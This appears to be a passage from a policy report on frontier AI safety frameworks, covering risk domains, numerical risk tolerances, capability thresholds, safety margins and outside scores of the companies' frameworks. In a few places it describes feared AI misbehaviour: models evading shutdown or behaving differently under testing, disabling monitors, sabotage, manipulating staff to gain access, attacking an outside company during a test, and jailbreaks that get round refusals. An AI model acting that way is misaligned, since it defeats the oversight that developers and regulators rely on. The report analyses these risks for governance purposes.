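The AI Office's *Code of Practice* (2025) gives signatories less freedom to choose. Every company that signs the safety and security chapter must assess four risks for each model with systemic risk:

1. chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents
2. loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model
3. large-scale cyberattacks
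4. harmful manipulation, such as the use of a model to distort public opinion or interfere in an election

Each signatory must also follow a structured process to look for other systemic risks. The signatory starts with possible risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole, drawing on what it knows about its own model and similar ones. It then considers whether each risk is specific to the most capable models, could significantly affect the EU market and could spread widely. For every systemic risk it identifies, it must develop scenarios of how the harm could happen.

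Under the Code, speed and irreversibility count towards treating a risk as systemic, but neither is required, so the Code leaves more room for slow harms than Meta's or OpenAI's criteria do. But each signatory runs its own search for systemic risks, and a company that doesn't want to find a fifth risk may well fail to identify one.

### The domains that developers track

All the frameworks in this table cover chemical and biological weapons, but they differ on other domains. Google DeepMind (2025) tracks harmful manipulation as well as the usual weapons and cyber risks. In April 2026 it added another kind of capability level, the Tracked Capability Level, in some domains.

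| Framework | Nuclear and radiological | Cyberattacks | Loss of control | Persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework, version 2 | Research only | In | AI self-improvement in; other autonomy risks research only | Out |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | In, but still under research | In | In; most levels exploratory | In; no levels yet |
| Anthropic, version 3.4 | Not named | No threshold of its own | In, as sabotage and automated research | Out |
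| Google DeepMind, version 3 | In | In | In | In |
| Meta, version 2 | Out | In | In, as failed testing or monitoring | Out |

OpenAI tracked persuasion in the first version of its Preparedness Framework and dropped it in the second. OpenAI argued that persuasion didn't fit its criteria and that many of the problems need society-wide solutions. It still bans the use of its products for political campaigning and investigates influence operations. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, accepts that society has a part to play but argues that OpenAI should at least have kept persuasion as a Research Category. The critique considers the inclusion of persuasion one of the best features of the original framework, because other companies' frameworks didn't include it.

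OpenAI's argument is stronger for ordinary propaganda, which tends to work slowly and has effects that are hard to separate from other influences. It is weaker for the extreme case in the first version, a model that could persuade almost anyone to act against their own interests. Such a model could do harm quickly, for instance by talking employees into giving it access to a power grid. OpenAI recognises part of this danger, because its research on long-range autonomy covers deceiving people as a step in an attack.

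Because of the EU Code, OpenAI's governance document covers manipulation again, but OpenAI calls its approach exploratory and prefers to monitor use after release. Monitoring is a reasonable way to find influence campaigns, which leave traces on the company's systems. It would do much less against a model that manipulated OpenAI's own staff before release.

Few harms could be worse than a nuclear attack, yet OpenAI moved nuclear weapons to its research categories because much of the necessary expertise is classified, so it can't fully study the risk by itself. It still trains its models to refuse help with such weapons and tests whether they do. An attacker would also need fissile material and specialised equipment, which is a good reason to expect less uplift from a chatbot. These obstacles apply less to radiological weapons, which spread radioactive material without a nuclear explosion,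 but those weapons would usually do far less damage and might not reach OpenAI's severity floor.

Every framework in the table covers loss of control, but the companies disagree about what the harm is. Meta treats the failure of a control as the outcome to prevent. It focuses on losing the ability to evaluate a model before deployment or monitor it in operation, for example because the model behaves differently when tested or disables its monitors. Meta assumes that such a failure would eventually lead to a catastrophe, so it doesn't have to predict which one. This makes the risk much easier to test. Anthropic similarly counts sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe substantially and irreversibly more likely, even if nobody has yet been hurt. Under SB 53, a model's escape from control counts only if it creates a material risk of harm above the law's threshold.

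### Short lists and unknown risks

The industry's main reason for short lists is that the measures in a framework are expensive and should be reserved for the risks that need them. The Frontier Model Forum recommends frameworks for risks that meet criteria much like Meta's four, and ordinary risk management for the rest. It adds that governments in different countries broadly agree about weapons and major cyberattacks, while views of many other AI harms vary by culture. A general-purpose model also has so many uses that a developer could speculate about its dangers indefinitely.

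The objection is that developers will miss any risk they haven't thought of. Meta concedes in a footnote that it can't claim to have anticipated every scenario and that "unknown unknowns" are always possible. It holds workshops with experts to look for new outcomes, and adds any that meet the four criteria. It also draws on serious incidents and near misses, which is valuable because a small incident can reveal a large risk. The break-in at Hugging Face fell far below OpenAI's severity floor, but it showed that models could attack an outside company during a test.

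The Forum says some developers also study how people use models after release and consult experts in fields their frameworks don't cover. But it adds that the harms in frameworks often happen with too little warning for a developer to react. Watching released models is therefore least useful for sudden, irreversible harms, the kind frameworks are meant to prevent. Adding more domains wouldn't fully solve the problem either, because a developer can only add risks that someone has already imagined. A developer could instead set aside part of its pre-release testing for outside experts to explore a model without a fixed list of harms, and commit in advance to delay the release if they find something serious that its framework doesn't cover.

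## How a risk tolerance is stated and turned into thresholds

Once a developer has chosen which harms to track, it can state how much risk of each it will accept. The standard form is a limit on a yearly probability:

P(harm ≥ S) ≤ p

S is a severity, such as 1,000 deaths, and p is the highest probability the developer will accept of at least that much harm in a year. For harms that people already cause without AI, a developer can limit the increase instead:

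P(harm ≥ S, with the model) − P(harm ≥ S, without the model) ≤ d

If the chance of such a harm is 2 in 10,000 a year without the model and the largest allowed increase, d, is 1 in 10,000, the developer may release the model only if the chance with the model is at most 3 in 10,000 a year.

In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024), Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung usually prefer the second form for existing dangers such as cyberattacks, and the first for new ones such as an AI system that escapes control. They want developers to state the increase in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks means far more deaths than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks.

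Severity can be hard to quantify, so *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) allows a developer to describe a scenario in words and limit only its probability. The paper's example is a chance of at most 10% a year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. This kind of limit is easier to understand and discuss, but it treats an hour-long power cut the same as a month-long one unless the developer defines "damage" more precisely.

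Either kind of limit needs a stated scope. Koessler and colleagues suggest counting harm anywhere in the world over 12 months, but they note that a biological weapon may take several years to develop, so a one-year limit could leave it out. A limit that covers fewer scenarios should also be stricter, because it covers only part of the total risk. US regulators of rocket launches used to set separate limits of 30 in a million for debris, toxic release and blast. They later replaced these with a combined limit of 100 in a million, which is close to the sum of the three.

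The phrase "without the model" is ambiguous too. If a developer compares each new model only with its previous one, small increases in risk can add up unnoticed. A fixed baseline, such as the risk before generative AI, avoids this. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) reports that developers use different baselines, including human performance, so two companies with the same d may be accepting different risks.

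### Numerical limits in older industries

Regulators of dangerous industries have used such limits for decades. Koessler and colleagues give these examples, some of them from a survey by Sandia National Laboratories in the United States:

| Field | Limit | What it applies to |
|---|---|---|
| US aviation | 1 in a billion per flight-hour | Failures that would prevent continued safe flight and landing |
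| British nuclear power | Unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year; broadly acceptable below 1 in a million | Death of a member of the public |
| Dutch nuclear power | 1 in 100,000 a year for 10 deaths; 1 in 10 million for 100; 1 in a billion for 1,000 | Large accidents |
| British transport of dangerous substances | Unacceptable at 1 in 10,000 a year; acceptable at 1 in a million | 1,000 deaths |
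| Swiss fixed installations and tunnels | Unacceptable at 1 in a billion a year; acceptable at 1 in 100 billion | 1,000 deaths |

The aviation limit amounts to one such failure in about 114,000 years of continuous flight by one aircraft. The Dutch limit becomes a hundred times stricter for every tenfold increase in deaths, because the regulator is especially averse to large accidents. A rule that held expected deaths constant would become only ten times stricter.

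British safety regulation divides risks into three bands. Risks above an upper limit are intolerable whatever it would cost to reduce them, and risks below a lower limit are broadly acceptable. In between, the operator must make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable", which means adding safeguards until the cost of the next one would be grossly disproportionate to its benefit. This principle comes from the Health and Safety at Work Act of 1974. Its advantage over a single limit is that a company in the middle band must keep looking for cheap improvements, while a company just below a single limit has no reason to do more. Critics say the principle is vague, encourages excessive caution and holds back innovation.

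People disagree about whether any of this carries over to AI, mainly because the estimates behind the limits are much weaker. Aircraft engineers can test parts for thousands of hours and combine the failure rates. AI developers have few past incidents to learn from and a poor understanding of why their systems fail. In misuse cases, they also have to predict what hostile people will do, and those people adapt. AI also lacks a good equivalent of the flight-hour, since the danger depends much more on who is using a model than on how long it runs.

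Another objection is that AI, like electricity, has too many uses for its makers to foresee or answer for all the consequences. Koessler and colleagues accept the concern but reply that courts already handle this problem by not holding people liable just for causing a harm. A regulator could limit the tolerance to certain effects, such as large disasters from a single event with no other company in between to hold responsible. This seems a good answer for the harms that safety frameworks cover, which are a small part of what AI can do.

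The older industries also don't agree on a number. For accidents that kill 1,000 people, the highest probability regulators accept ranges from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion a year. Most regulators seem to have copied their figures from other industries or countries, and few did a systematic cost-benefit analysis. Maritime regulators did weigh benefits, but they measured them by company revenue, which would miss much of the value of a scientific discovery made with AI. An AI developer can reasonably borrow the form of these limits, but the public would learn very little about the level of risk from a statement that it is "in line with other industries".

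### From a tolerance to a pair of thresholds

Campos and colleagues, most of whom work at SaferAI, an organisation that specialises in AI risk management, propose four steps for turning a tolerance into something a developer can test:

1. **Set the tolerance.** It can take either of the forms above, and ideally a regulator would set it.
2. **Build a risk model.** The developer breaks each scenario into steps on the way from the AI model to the harm, and experts estimate how likely or how large each step is.
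3. **Choose an indicator of risk.** This is a measurable signal, usually a test result, with a threshold. Experts might work out, for example, which hacking task a model would have to complete to raise a criminal group's chance of getting malware into a large American company by 10 percentage points.
4. **Work out how strong the safeguards must be.** The developer sets a second threshold, this time for a measure of the safeguards, which it must meet once the model reaches the first.

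The tolerance, the risk threshold and the safeguard threshold depend on one another, so fixing any two determines the third. In practice, developers have few safeguards against the worst risks and can't easily strengthen them, so their main choice is how capable a model to build. Campos and colleagues want developers who can't meet the safeguard threshold to stop development until they can.

Suppose, as an invented example, that fifty groups a year try to make a biological weapon, and each has a one-in-a-million chance of success. The yearly risk is 50 × 0.000001, or 0.00005. The developer will accept a rise in that risk of at most 0.0001. Its experts estimate that a model with a certain score on a laboratory test would multiply a group's chance of success by 10. If all fifty groups used the model, the risk would be 0.0005, a rise of 0.00045. Safeguards must therefore remove 0.00035 of the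 rise, or about 78%.

In general, if B is the risk without the model and m is the multiplier, the share of the increase that safeguards must remove is:

1 − d / (B × (m − 1))

| Multiplier | Yearly risk with no safeguards | Rise | Share to remove | Groups to stop, out of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.00015 | 0.0001 | None | 0 |
| 10 | 0.0005 | 0.00045 | 78% | 39 |
| 30 | 0.0015 | 0.00145 | 93% | 47 |
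| 100 | 0.005 | 0.00495 | 98% | 49 |

The capability threshold in this example is the test score that corresponds to a multiplier of 3, because a less capable model stays within the tolerance even without safeguards. The demands on safeguards rise quickly above that score. With a multiplier of 100, one group that gets past the safeguards uses up almost the whole tolerance.

The last column also shows why a developer has to choose its measure of safeguards carefully. A filter that blocks 78% of dangerous requests doesn't stop 78% of groups, because a group can try again. If each attempt independently had a 22% chance of success, 71% of groups would get a request through within five attempts. The developer would need to measure how often a determined group fails after many attempts, which takes far longer than counting blocked requests.

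In a fictional example from Campos and colleagues, a developer must protect a model at security level 3 if it solves 60% of Cybench, a public set of hacking problems, to keep the risk of $500 million in economic damage below 1% a year. Security levels describe how hard it is for different attackers to steal a model. Protection against theft wouldn't stop a criminal who paid for access, so a real rule would need a second safeguard threshold, for instance on how often users get round the model's refusals. Campos and colleagues provide for this with separate measures for containment and deployment. They also include a third kind of measure, for evidence that a dangerously capable model is itself safe, but wrote in early 2025 that no method could yet provide strong evidence of this.

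The paper treats the tolerance as a budget that a company divides among risks. A company that wants an excellent coding model might give cyberattacks a larger share and accept less risk elsewhere. Dividing a budget prevents the common mistake of applying the full tolerance to each risk separately. If the developer in the invented example allowed a rise of 0.0001 in each of four domains, the total could reach 0.0004. But a budget also lets a company use most of its tolerance on its most profitable products, so outsiders would need to see how it was divided.

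### Models that put numbers on the risk

Published attempts to carry out the second step have mostly dealt with cyberattacks. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, calculate the expected yearly harm from each kind of attack as:

number of attempts × chance of success × harm per success

They do this once without AI and once with it, and add up the differences. They then multiply the result by a factor for how widely people can obtain the model. The factor is 1 for public access through the developer's servers, lower for restricted access, and possibly higher for open weights.

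One estimate of the harm without AI is $500 billion a year worldwide, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Losses reported to the FBI in 2024 came to only $16.6 billion, from about 860,000 complaints, so a threshold based on reported crime would be far too low. An increase of $1 billion a year would be 0.2% of the central estimate, which is too small to detect in statistics this uncertain. A developer that sets a limit on the increase in harm therefore has to calculate that increase from a model of attacks.

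Anterola and colleagues describe their other inputs as illustrative assumptions. They find the evidence on biological weapons too limited to support any numerical threshold, which is a problem because every major framework covers these weapons.

Expected harm also differs from the probability limit at the start of this section. A guaranteed loss of $1 billion a year and a 1% chance each year of losing $100 billion have the same expected harm, but only the second risks a catastrophe. A developer worried about catastrophes would need a separate limit for the largest losses, or a rule like the Dutch one, which becomes stricter as the harm grows.

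*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) presents a more detailed set of models. Its nine scenarios range from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. Each has four factors: the number of attackers, how often each one attacks, the chance of success and the damage. To estimate the chance of success, the paper splits an attack into stages, such as getting into a network and moving through it, and multiplies the chances of completing each one.

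Because of this multiplication, modest help at every stage can greatly increase the risk. If an attack has five stages and the attacker has a 50% chance of completing each one, the attack succeeds about 3% of the time. If AI raises each chance to 60%, it succeeds almost 8% of the time. If AI also led to 50% more attacks, the expected damage would be about 3.7 times as high as without AI.

The team first estimated the risk with little or no use of AI. Then it asked how each factor would change if attackers had a model that could complete particular tasks from the benchmarks Cybench and BountyBench. For one scenario, ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized companies, nine of the 43 human experts the team approached gave estimates, discussed their disagreements and then revised their estimates. For the other scenarios, the team prompted Claude Sonnet 4.5 to answer as five different security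 experts, and one human expert checked the results for implausible values. A computer then drew many random combinations from the estimates to produce a range for the total risk.

The best AI available in October 2025 increased the expected damage in seven of the nine scenarios, most of all in amateur phishing. That AI could complete 55% of Cybench tasks and 12.5% of BountyBench tasks. The estimated risk fell in the other two scenarios, state espionage and ransomware against large companies. The team attributes this partly to Claude's prediction that AI tools would hinder skilled attackers, and partly to Claude giving narrower ranges than the baseline, which cut off the high values and lowered the average. At least some of the fall therefore comes from the method. When the team assumed an AI that could complete all the benchmark tasks they had used, total risk was significantly higher than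 with the 2025 AI.

Claude's probability estimates were within 6% of the human experts' on average and never more than 15% away. For quantities such as the number of attackers, Claude's figures were up to 70% lower, and the two sets of estimates of the total increase could differ by more than a factor of ten. In the invented example, a rise ten times larger would raise the share that safeguards must remove from 78% to 98%, so a developer could justify very different safeguards depending on whose estimates it used.

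The human experts may also have been wrong. One gave a figure that was a third of the baseline, apparently having overlooked it, and another gave the same answer however difficult the task was. There are almost no data on failed attacks, because neither attackers nor victims publish them. The models also leave out improvements in defence. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. They think publishing the numbers is useful because experts can find out which inputs they disagree about, which they can't do when an assessment only calls the risk "moderate".

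### Using the estimates to choose capability thresholds

Koessler and colleagues recommend that a company define how much risk is too much, use risk models to find the capabilities that would push risk above that level, and then base its decisions mainly on whether a model has those capabilities. Test results are much less uncertain than estimates of harm, but the company still needs an estimate to know how much risk a capability threshold allows.

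One of their reasons is that a common unit, such as expected deaths, lets a company treat the risks of cyberattacks and biological weapons consistently. Without one, it could accept ten times as much risk in one domain as in the other and not notice. Another is that a company under pressure to release a finished model can easily argue that the remaining risk is acceptable, and a limit set beforehand makes this harder. Regulators would benefit too, because they could set the limit and let companies find the cheapest way to meet it.

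An estimate can also show that a threshold is too strict. Koessler and colleagues observed in 2024 that companies mostly asked whether a capability could cause a disaster, not how likely that was. A capability that sounds alarming may add little risk if few groups want to cause the harm or can get access to the model.

Their main doubt is whether anyone can make the estimates well enough. Companies know what their models can do and how customers use them, while governments hold intelligence on hostile groups and weak points in society. In the invented example, a developer could test how much its model helps a novice, but it would have to guess the number of groups, given as fifty. They also worry that a strict limit gives companies a reason to produce low estimates. They suggest using outside assessors and asking each one about a single stage, such as acquiring a biological agent or releasing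 it. An assessor who sees only one stage would find it harder to steer the total risk estimate towards a desired result.

For these reasons, they want risk thresholds to inform decisions without determining them. If an estimate exceeds the limit, the company might have to notify its board or a regulator, or run more thorough tests. They would also let a company keep a capability threshold that looks too weak by its own estimates, if the capability is very beneficial or the estimates seem unreliable. This is realistic, but it gives the company back much of the freedom that the limit was supposed to remove. A company would probably use the exception more carefully if it had to publish the estimate and its reasons for setting it aside.

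### Safety margins

A developer can allow for errors in its estimates by acting before the risk reaches the level it considers unacceptable. In the invented example, the developer believed that its model multiplied a group's chance of success by 10, so it built safeguards that remove 78% of the increase. If the multiplier is really 30, safeguards must remove 93%. The existing safeguards would leave an increase of about 0.0003, three times what the developer meant to accept, even though it followed its own procedure.

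Errors in other estimates have similar effects. If the model attracted newcomers, so that a hundred groups tried instead of fifty, safeguards would have to remove 89% of the increase at a multiplier of 10. If the developer built safeguards for a multiplier of 30 and they removed 85% of the increase instead of 93%, the remaining increase would be more than twice the tolerance.

The developer can add a margin by using a cautious value for each uncertain number, or by requiring safeguards at a lower test score. Either approach can require safeguards for many more models. In the example, a model with a multiplier of 3 needs no safeguards. But if the true multiplier might be three times the measured one, the developer would have to add safeguards as soon as tests showed any uplift. Many useful biology models would probably need safeguards under that standard.

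The right margin also depends on how the uncertainty is distributed. Suppose the developer is 90% sure that the multiplier is 10 but thinks there is a 10% chance that it is 100. The average rise is 0.9 × 0.00045 + 0.1 × 0.00495, or 0.0009, and more than half of it comes from the unlikely case. The safeguards would have to remove 89% of the average rise, compared with 78% of the rise if the multiplier is 10. Similarly, in Murray and colleagues' ransomware model, a few very high values pulled the average of the human experts' estimates above the whole middle half of their range. A developer that planned for the typical estimate would underestimate the risk. Developers should therefore state whether their tolerance applies to the best guess, the average or a cautious upper estimate.

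Koessler and colleagues recommend larger margins for more serious and less reversible harms. This makes sense because a developer can correct its estimate after a small harm, but correcting it after an epidemic would be too late.

### What the EU's Code requires

Measure 4.1 of the AI Office's Code of Practice makes several of these steps a duty for companies that sign its safety and security chapter. For each systemic risk, a signatory must:

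1. define measurable tiers in terms of the model's capabilities, to which it may add the model's tendencies, estimates of risk or other suitable measures
2. include at least one tier that the model hasn't reached
3. describe how it will use the tiers to decide whether each risk, and the overall risk, is acceptable
4. justify why deciding in this way ensures that the risks are acceptable
5. apply the tiers with a safety margin

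A company may use other criteria if tiers don't suit a risk, but not for the four risks that every signatory must assess. The second condition means that there must always be a tier the model hasn't reached. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has no level above Critical, so after Astra reached that level in cybersecurity, the framework's levels alone would not have satisfied the Code for that model. The company must also outline the safeguards each tier would require and estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its models has reached.

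As in the invented example, the margin must allow for changes in the source of the risk, such as a model that becomes more capable after the assessment. It must also allow for weaknesses in the assessment, such as tests that fail to bring out a model's full abilities, and for safeguards that people get round or switch off. The Code says only that the margin must be "appropriate". A company must describe its margins in the report it gives the AI Office on each model, along with the foreseeable conditions under which its justification would no longer hold.

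If the risk is unacceptable, or the company can foresee that it soon will be, the company must act before going further. It can add safeguards, restrict the model or withdraw it, and must then reassess the risk.

The Code doesn't set the tolerance itself. It requires companies to estimate the probability and severity of each systemic risk, but it accepts a word such as "moderate" as an estimate. A company can therefore have measurable tiers without stating what probability of disaster they represent. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) argues more broadly that no major framework for AI regulation has defined acceptable risk in measurable terms. The Code's best answer to this criticism is its requirement that companies justify their tiers. A company would struggle to explain why a tier keeps risk acceptable without saying what "acceptable" means, and the AI Office could reject an explanation that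 doesn't define it.

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that companies choose their own acceptable level of risk under the Code, but argues that setting the tiers in advance stops them from adjusting that level just before a release. The protection may be weaker than that, because a company can finalise its first framework as late as two weeks before it puts the model on the market, when it probably has most of its test results. It can also revise the framework later if it records what it changed and why. The AI Office must receive each new version in full within five business days, though the public may see only a summary. The Office can therefore see when a company has loosened a tier shortly before a model would have reached it.

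## What developers have published as their tolerances

The frameworks that OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and xAI had in force in mid-2026 describe dangerous abilities and safeguards against them, but don't state the highest probability of a catastrophe that each company will accept. OpenAI, Meta and xAI promise to proceed only if the remaining risk is "acceptable" or something similar. Anthropic doesn't promise this unconditionally, but it commits to publishing an analysis of the remaining risk and explaining whether the benefits justify it.

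OpenAI comes closest to addressing the question directly, with a section in its Frontier Governance Framework on deciding whether a risk is acceptable. OpenAI writes there that it considers the scale and probability of harm, checks the model against a set of risk tiers and adds safety margins. The decision also reflects "a holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". OpenAI doesn't specify in that section what level of risk would be too high. It does set in advance the test scores that suggest a model may have reached a threshold, but it doesn't publish them in the framework.

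### Thresholds for biological and chemical weapons

| Threshold | Who gets help | What they can do with it | Compared with | Main term without a measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Novices with a basic technical background | Create a known threat | Tools available in 2021 | "meaningful" |
| OpenAI, Critical | Experts, or nobody if the model works alone | Develop a highly dangerous new threat, or have the model make a regulated or new one | Not stated | "highly dangerous" |
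| Anthropic, non-novel weapons | People with, for example, an undergraduate science degree | Create or obtain a weapon, and use it | Not stated | "significantly help" |
| Anthropic, novel weapons | A well-funded team | Design and use a weapon whose effects could match COVID-19 | The best AI models of 2023 | "functionally substitute" |
| Meta, High | Unskilled or expert groups, depending on the scenario | Carry out any of Meta's threat scenarios | Not stated | "substantially contribute" |
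| Meta, Critical | The same groups | The same scenarios | Not stated | "uniquely enable" |
| Google DeepMind, uplift level 1 | People with low to medium resources | Cause additional expected harm in the company's reference scenarios | Not stated | "severe scale" |

Google DeepMind's row describes version 3 of its framework, from September 2025, which the company has since revised.

OpenAI's High level is the easiest to test, because it specifies the people, the task and the baseline. Suppose an evaluator gives 100 novices the tools of 2021 and another 100 the same tools plus the model, and asks both groups to do a harmless laboratory task that resembles making a weapon. Five people succeed in the first group and twelve in the second. The success rate is more than twice as high in the second group, but 88 of the 100 people with the model still fail, and the difference falls just short of the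 usual standard for statistical significance. OpenAI's definition doesn't settle whether this help is "meaningful".

Few outsiders could run such a trial, because the thresholds concern what a model can do before the company adds safeguards, and the public version may refuse to help. An outside evaluator would need the company's cooperation or a model with open weights.

OpenAI scrutinises chemical weapons less directly than biological ones. It prioritises biological tests because biological threats are potentially more severe, and uses the results as indicators for the whole biological and chemical category. A model that is unusually good at chemistry but mediocre at biology could therefore look safer than it is.

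OpenAI's Critical level has two parts. The first is met if an expert could use the model to develop a new threat comparable to the agents in the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention's most dangerous class. The second is met if the model can complete the whole production cycle without human intervention. An evaluator could test the second by connecting the model to laboratory equipment and having it make a harmless organism. The first is harder to test because nobody can safely try to develop such a threat.

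Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons is more detailed but has the same problem. Anthropic imagines a team with millions of dollars and support from recent PhD graduates of leading programmes. A model reaches the threshold if the team could use it in place of one of the world's leading specialists, of whom there might be only hundreds. Even if an outsider asked some of those specialists to compare the model's advice with their own, and they found it equally good on every question, someone would still have to judge whether the team could complete a project.

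Meta applies the phrase "substantially contribute" to three kinds of outcome: people with low or moderate skills obtaining known weapons of medium impact, skilled groups obtaining weapons as damaging as the worst known agents, and skilled groups developing novel biological weapons. Meta gives examples of abilities that would help, such as PhD-level knowledge of a particular agent or skill with biological design software. It withholds the detailed steps of each scenario while it works out how to balance transparency and security. It also has no fixed set of tests. Readers of its preparedness reports can check whether the published results support its rating, but they can't know beforehand which results would change it.

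"Uniquely enable" seems much more demanding than "substantially contribute". Taken literally, it wouldn't cover a model if a group could carry out the scenario some other way, even a far harder or more expensive one. A model can also reach Meta's Critical level through dangers during development, and the standard there is "substantially contribute".

Google DeepMind's wording comes closest to the form of a tolerance, because expected harm combines probability with severity. But to apply it, the company has to estimate how many people would try to cause the harm and how often they would succeed. Without those estimates, an outsider can't tell how much added harm the level represents.

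### What may remain after safeguards

The companies describe the risk they will accept after adding safeguards even more briefly.

OpenAI promises safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. Meta promises to reduce the risk to the level of a model rated "moderate or lower", which it defines as one that could not substantially contribute to any threat scenario. Both Meta's threshold and its tolerance for deployment depend on the word "substantially", which Meta does not define.

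Anthropic recommends that every frontier developer make a "strong argument" about misuse of its model. For known weapons, the argument should establish that individuals and fairly small teams won't become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe by using the model or stealing its weights. This limits the increase in risk, but Anthropic doesn't put a number on "significantly".

Anthropic expects to keep meeting this recommendation but doesn't guarantee it. It states no such expectation for novel weapons, where it thinks the industry would probably need security at about level four on the five-level scale from the research organisation RAND. In its own plan, Anthropic promises protections at least as strong as those it uses against known weapons, covering more kinds of use. It may do better in practice, but its policy allows more risk from novel weapons than its recommendation for the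 industry would.

### xAI's numerical limits

xAI used to publish actual numbers. Its Risk Management Framework of August 2025 set two conditions for deploying a system, which *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a post on the blog ailabwatch, quotes. The system had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 "restricted queries", and it had to give dishonest responses less than half the time on a test called MASK.

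Inspect Evals' *MASK*, a page in a British government collection of AI tests, explains that MASK measures whether a model contradicts its own beliefs when someone pressures it to lie, so a mistaken model doesn't count as dishonest. The limit was generous, since a model that lied under pressure 49% of the time would have met it.

Both figures are rates of behaviour on a test, not probabilities of harm. If a model answers 5% of restricted queries, malicious users who send 1,000 a year get 50 answers, and those who send 100,000 get 5,000. The harm also depends on how useful the answers are. A weak model that answers 4% of questions about weapons may help nobody, while an expert model with the same rate could give a capable group the one piece of advice it lacks.

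The rate also depends on which questions the tester chooses. A model that answers 10 of 100 difficult queries fails xAI's condition, but it passes if the tester adds 150 crude requests that it always refuses, because the rate falls to 4%. According to *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, xAI also didn't specify whether the limit applied to jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. A determined attacker would use them, so a rate measured without them would be a poor guide to the risk.

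Still, xAI's thresholds were precise enough for a blogger to challenge the company. When xAI released a coding model, Grok Code Fast 1, it wrote that the model's MASK results weren't a serious concern because it didn't expect people to use the model widely as a general assistant. The model probably didn't meet the limit, since xAI would otherwise have had little reason to give this explanation. The ailabwatch post pointed out that the limit had no exception for particular uses. It also called the thresholds "near-meaningless" as evidence of safety.

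xAI has since replaced that framework twice. xAI (2025) published a version dated 30 December to comply with California's law, and *Grok 4.20 System Card*, which xAI released in April 2026, describes testing a model under it for weapons, cyber and manipulation risks. The next version, from xAI (2026), took effect on 30 June, and its sections on assessing, accepting and reducing risk contain no numerical limits.

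xAI promises to apply acceptance criteria with a margin of security and to reach "an overall judgment based on all the available evidence". Its sentence about reviewing risk tiers and adding safety margins is identical to one in the governance framework that OpenAI had published a month earlier. OpenAI then defines its tiers, but xAI's sections on risk don't define any.

### SaferAI's scores

SaferAI's December 2025 study is the most detailed attempt to measure these gaps. Stelling and colleagues scored twelve frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in older industries. For each of the 780 scores, they gave reasons, supporting quotations and suggestions for improvement.

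Anthropic scored highest overall, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%, with a median of 18%. A company that matched the best of the twelve on every criterion would have scored 54%. It would have scored 39% on the group of criteria that includes risk tolerance, the lowest of the four groups, compared with 75% on governance. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies can copy governance from other industries, while some methods for analysing AI risk are still being developed.

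Every developer in the study scored below 25% on defining a risk tolerance, which had to include both a probability and a severity of harm. The study criticises the use of words such as "severe" and "acceptable" without a measurable condition, though the condition can be qualitative.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is fairly detailed but falls short of this definition. It specifies a severity by defining severe harm, but it gives no probability for harm of that size and no condition that would show when safeguards have "sufficiently" minimised the risk. OpenAI could fill this gap by promising, for example, to keep the yearly chance of such harm below 1 in 10,000. A qualitative alternative might be to promise not to deploy a model if a team of outside experts could get a complete weapons protocol from it within a month.

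xAI's scores support the distinction between test results and risk. METR lists xAI's Risk Management Framework, with its two numerical limits, among the frameworks published by December 2025. If that was the version the study scored, the limits weren't enough to lift xAI to 25%.

Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that their scoring involves subjective judgement, that a company's documents may not reflect its practice, and that they assess whether a commitment is present, not how good it is. The last limitation matters a great deal for tolerances, because a company that openly accepted a 10% yearly chance of disaster could score better on this criterion than a careful company that named no figure. They also measured companies against an ideal that SaferAI had helped to write, so a low score partly reflects disagreement about what a framework should contain.

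Several of the scored documents are now out of date. METR's list includes version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy and the first version of Meta's framework, and both companies have since replaced them. Microsoft also reissued its framework in February 2026 and expects to revise it significantly again.

The new texts from Anthropic, Meta and xAI probably wouldn't change the finding on tolerance. Anthropic now describes its weapons thresholds precisely and promises to analyse the absolute risk that remains after its safeguards, which might earn it more credit elsewhere. But it has dropped its earlier commitment to reduce its models' absolute risk to acceptable levels whatever other developers do. Meta makes further development of a Critical model depend on "acceptable levels" of catastrophic risk, which it doesn't define, and xAI has removed its figures. OpenAI has added the governance framework.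 It describes its new tiers for biological and chemical weapons as a system that "quantifies" capabilities, but they contain no quantities and mostly repeat the High and Critical definitions.

### The Future of Life Institute's grades

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion by a different method. Seven experts read the evidence on nine companies, chose their own weights and gave letter grades, which the institute averaged. The index's section on safety frameworks covers the same four areas as SaferAI's study.

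| Company | Grade for safety framework |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | B- |
| OpenAI | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C |
| Meta | C- |
| xAI | D |
| Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud | D- |
| DeepSeek, Mistral | F |

Anthropic comes first in both assessments, with a B- in one and 34% in the other, though the two scales aren't comparable. The reviewers' advice matches SaferAI's criticism. They want Anthropic to replace its qualitative thresholds with quantitative ones tied to risk, and they want OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta to make theirs measurable. They considered xAI's thresholds effectively non-binding because they found no procedure connecting a breach to a deployment decision.

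The lower grades are harder to interpret. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud have no published framework, and the institute says their grades largely reflect Chinese regulation. Their grades were still within one step of xAI's, although xAI had published a framework. The institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026, shortly after OpenAI published its governance framework but before xAI's current framework and the latest version of Anthropic's policy appeared.

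### Whether a tolerance needs a number

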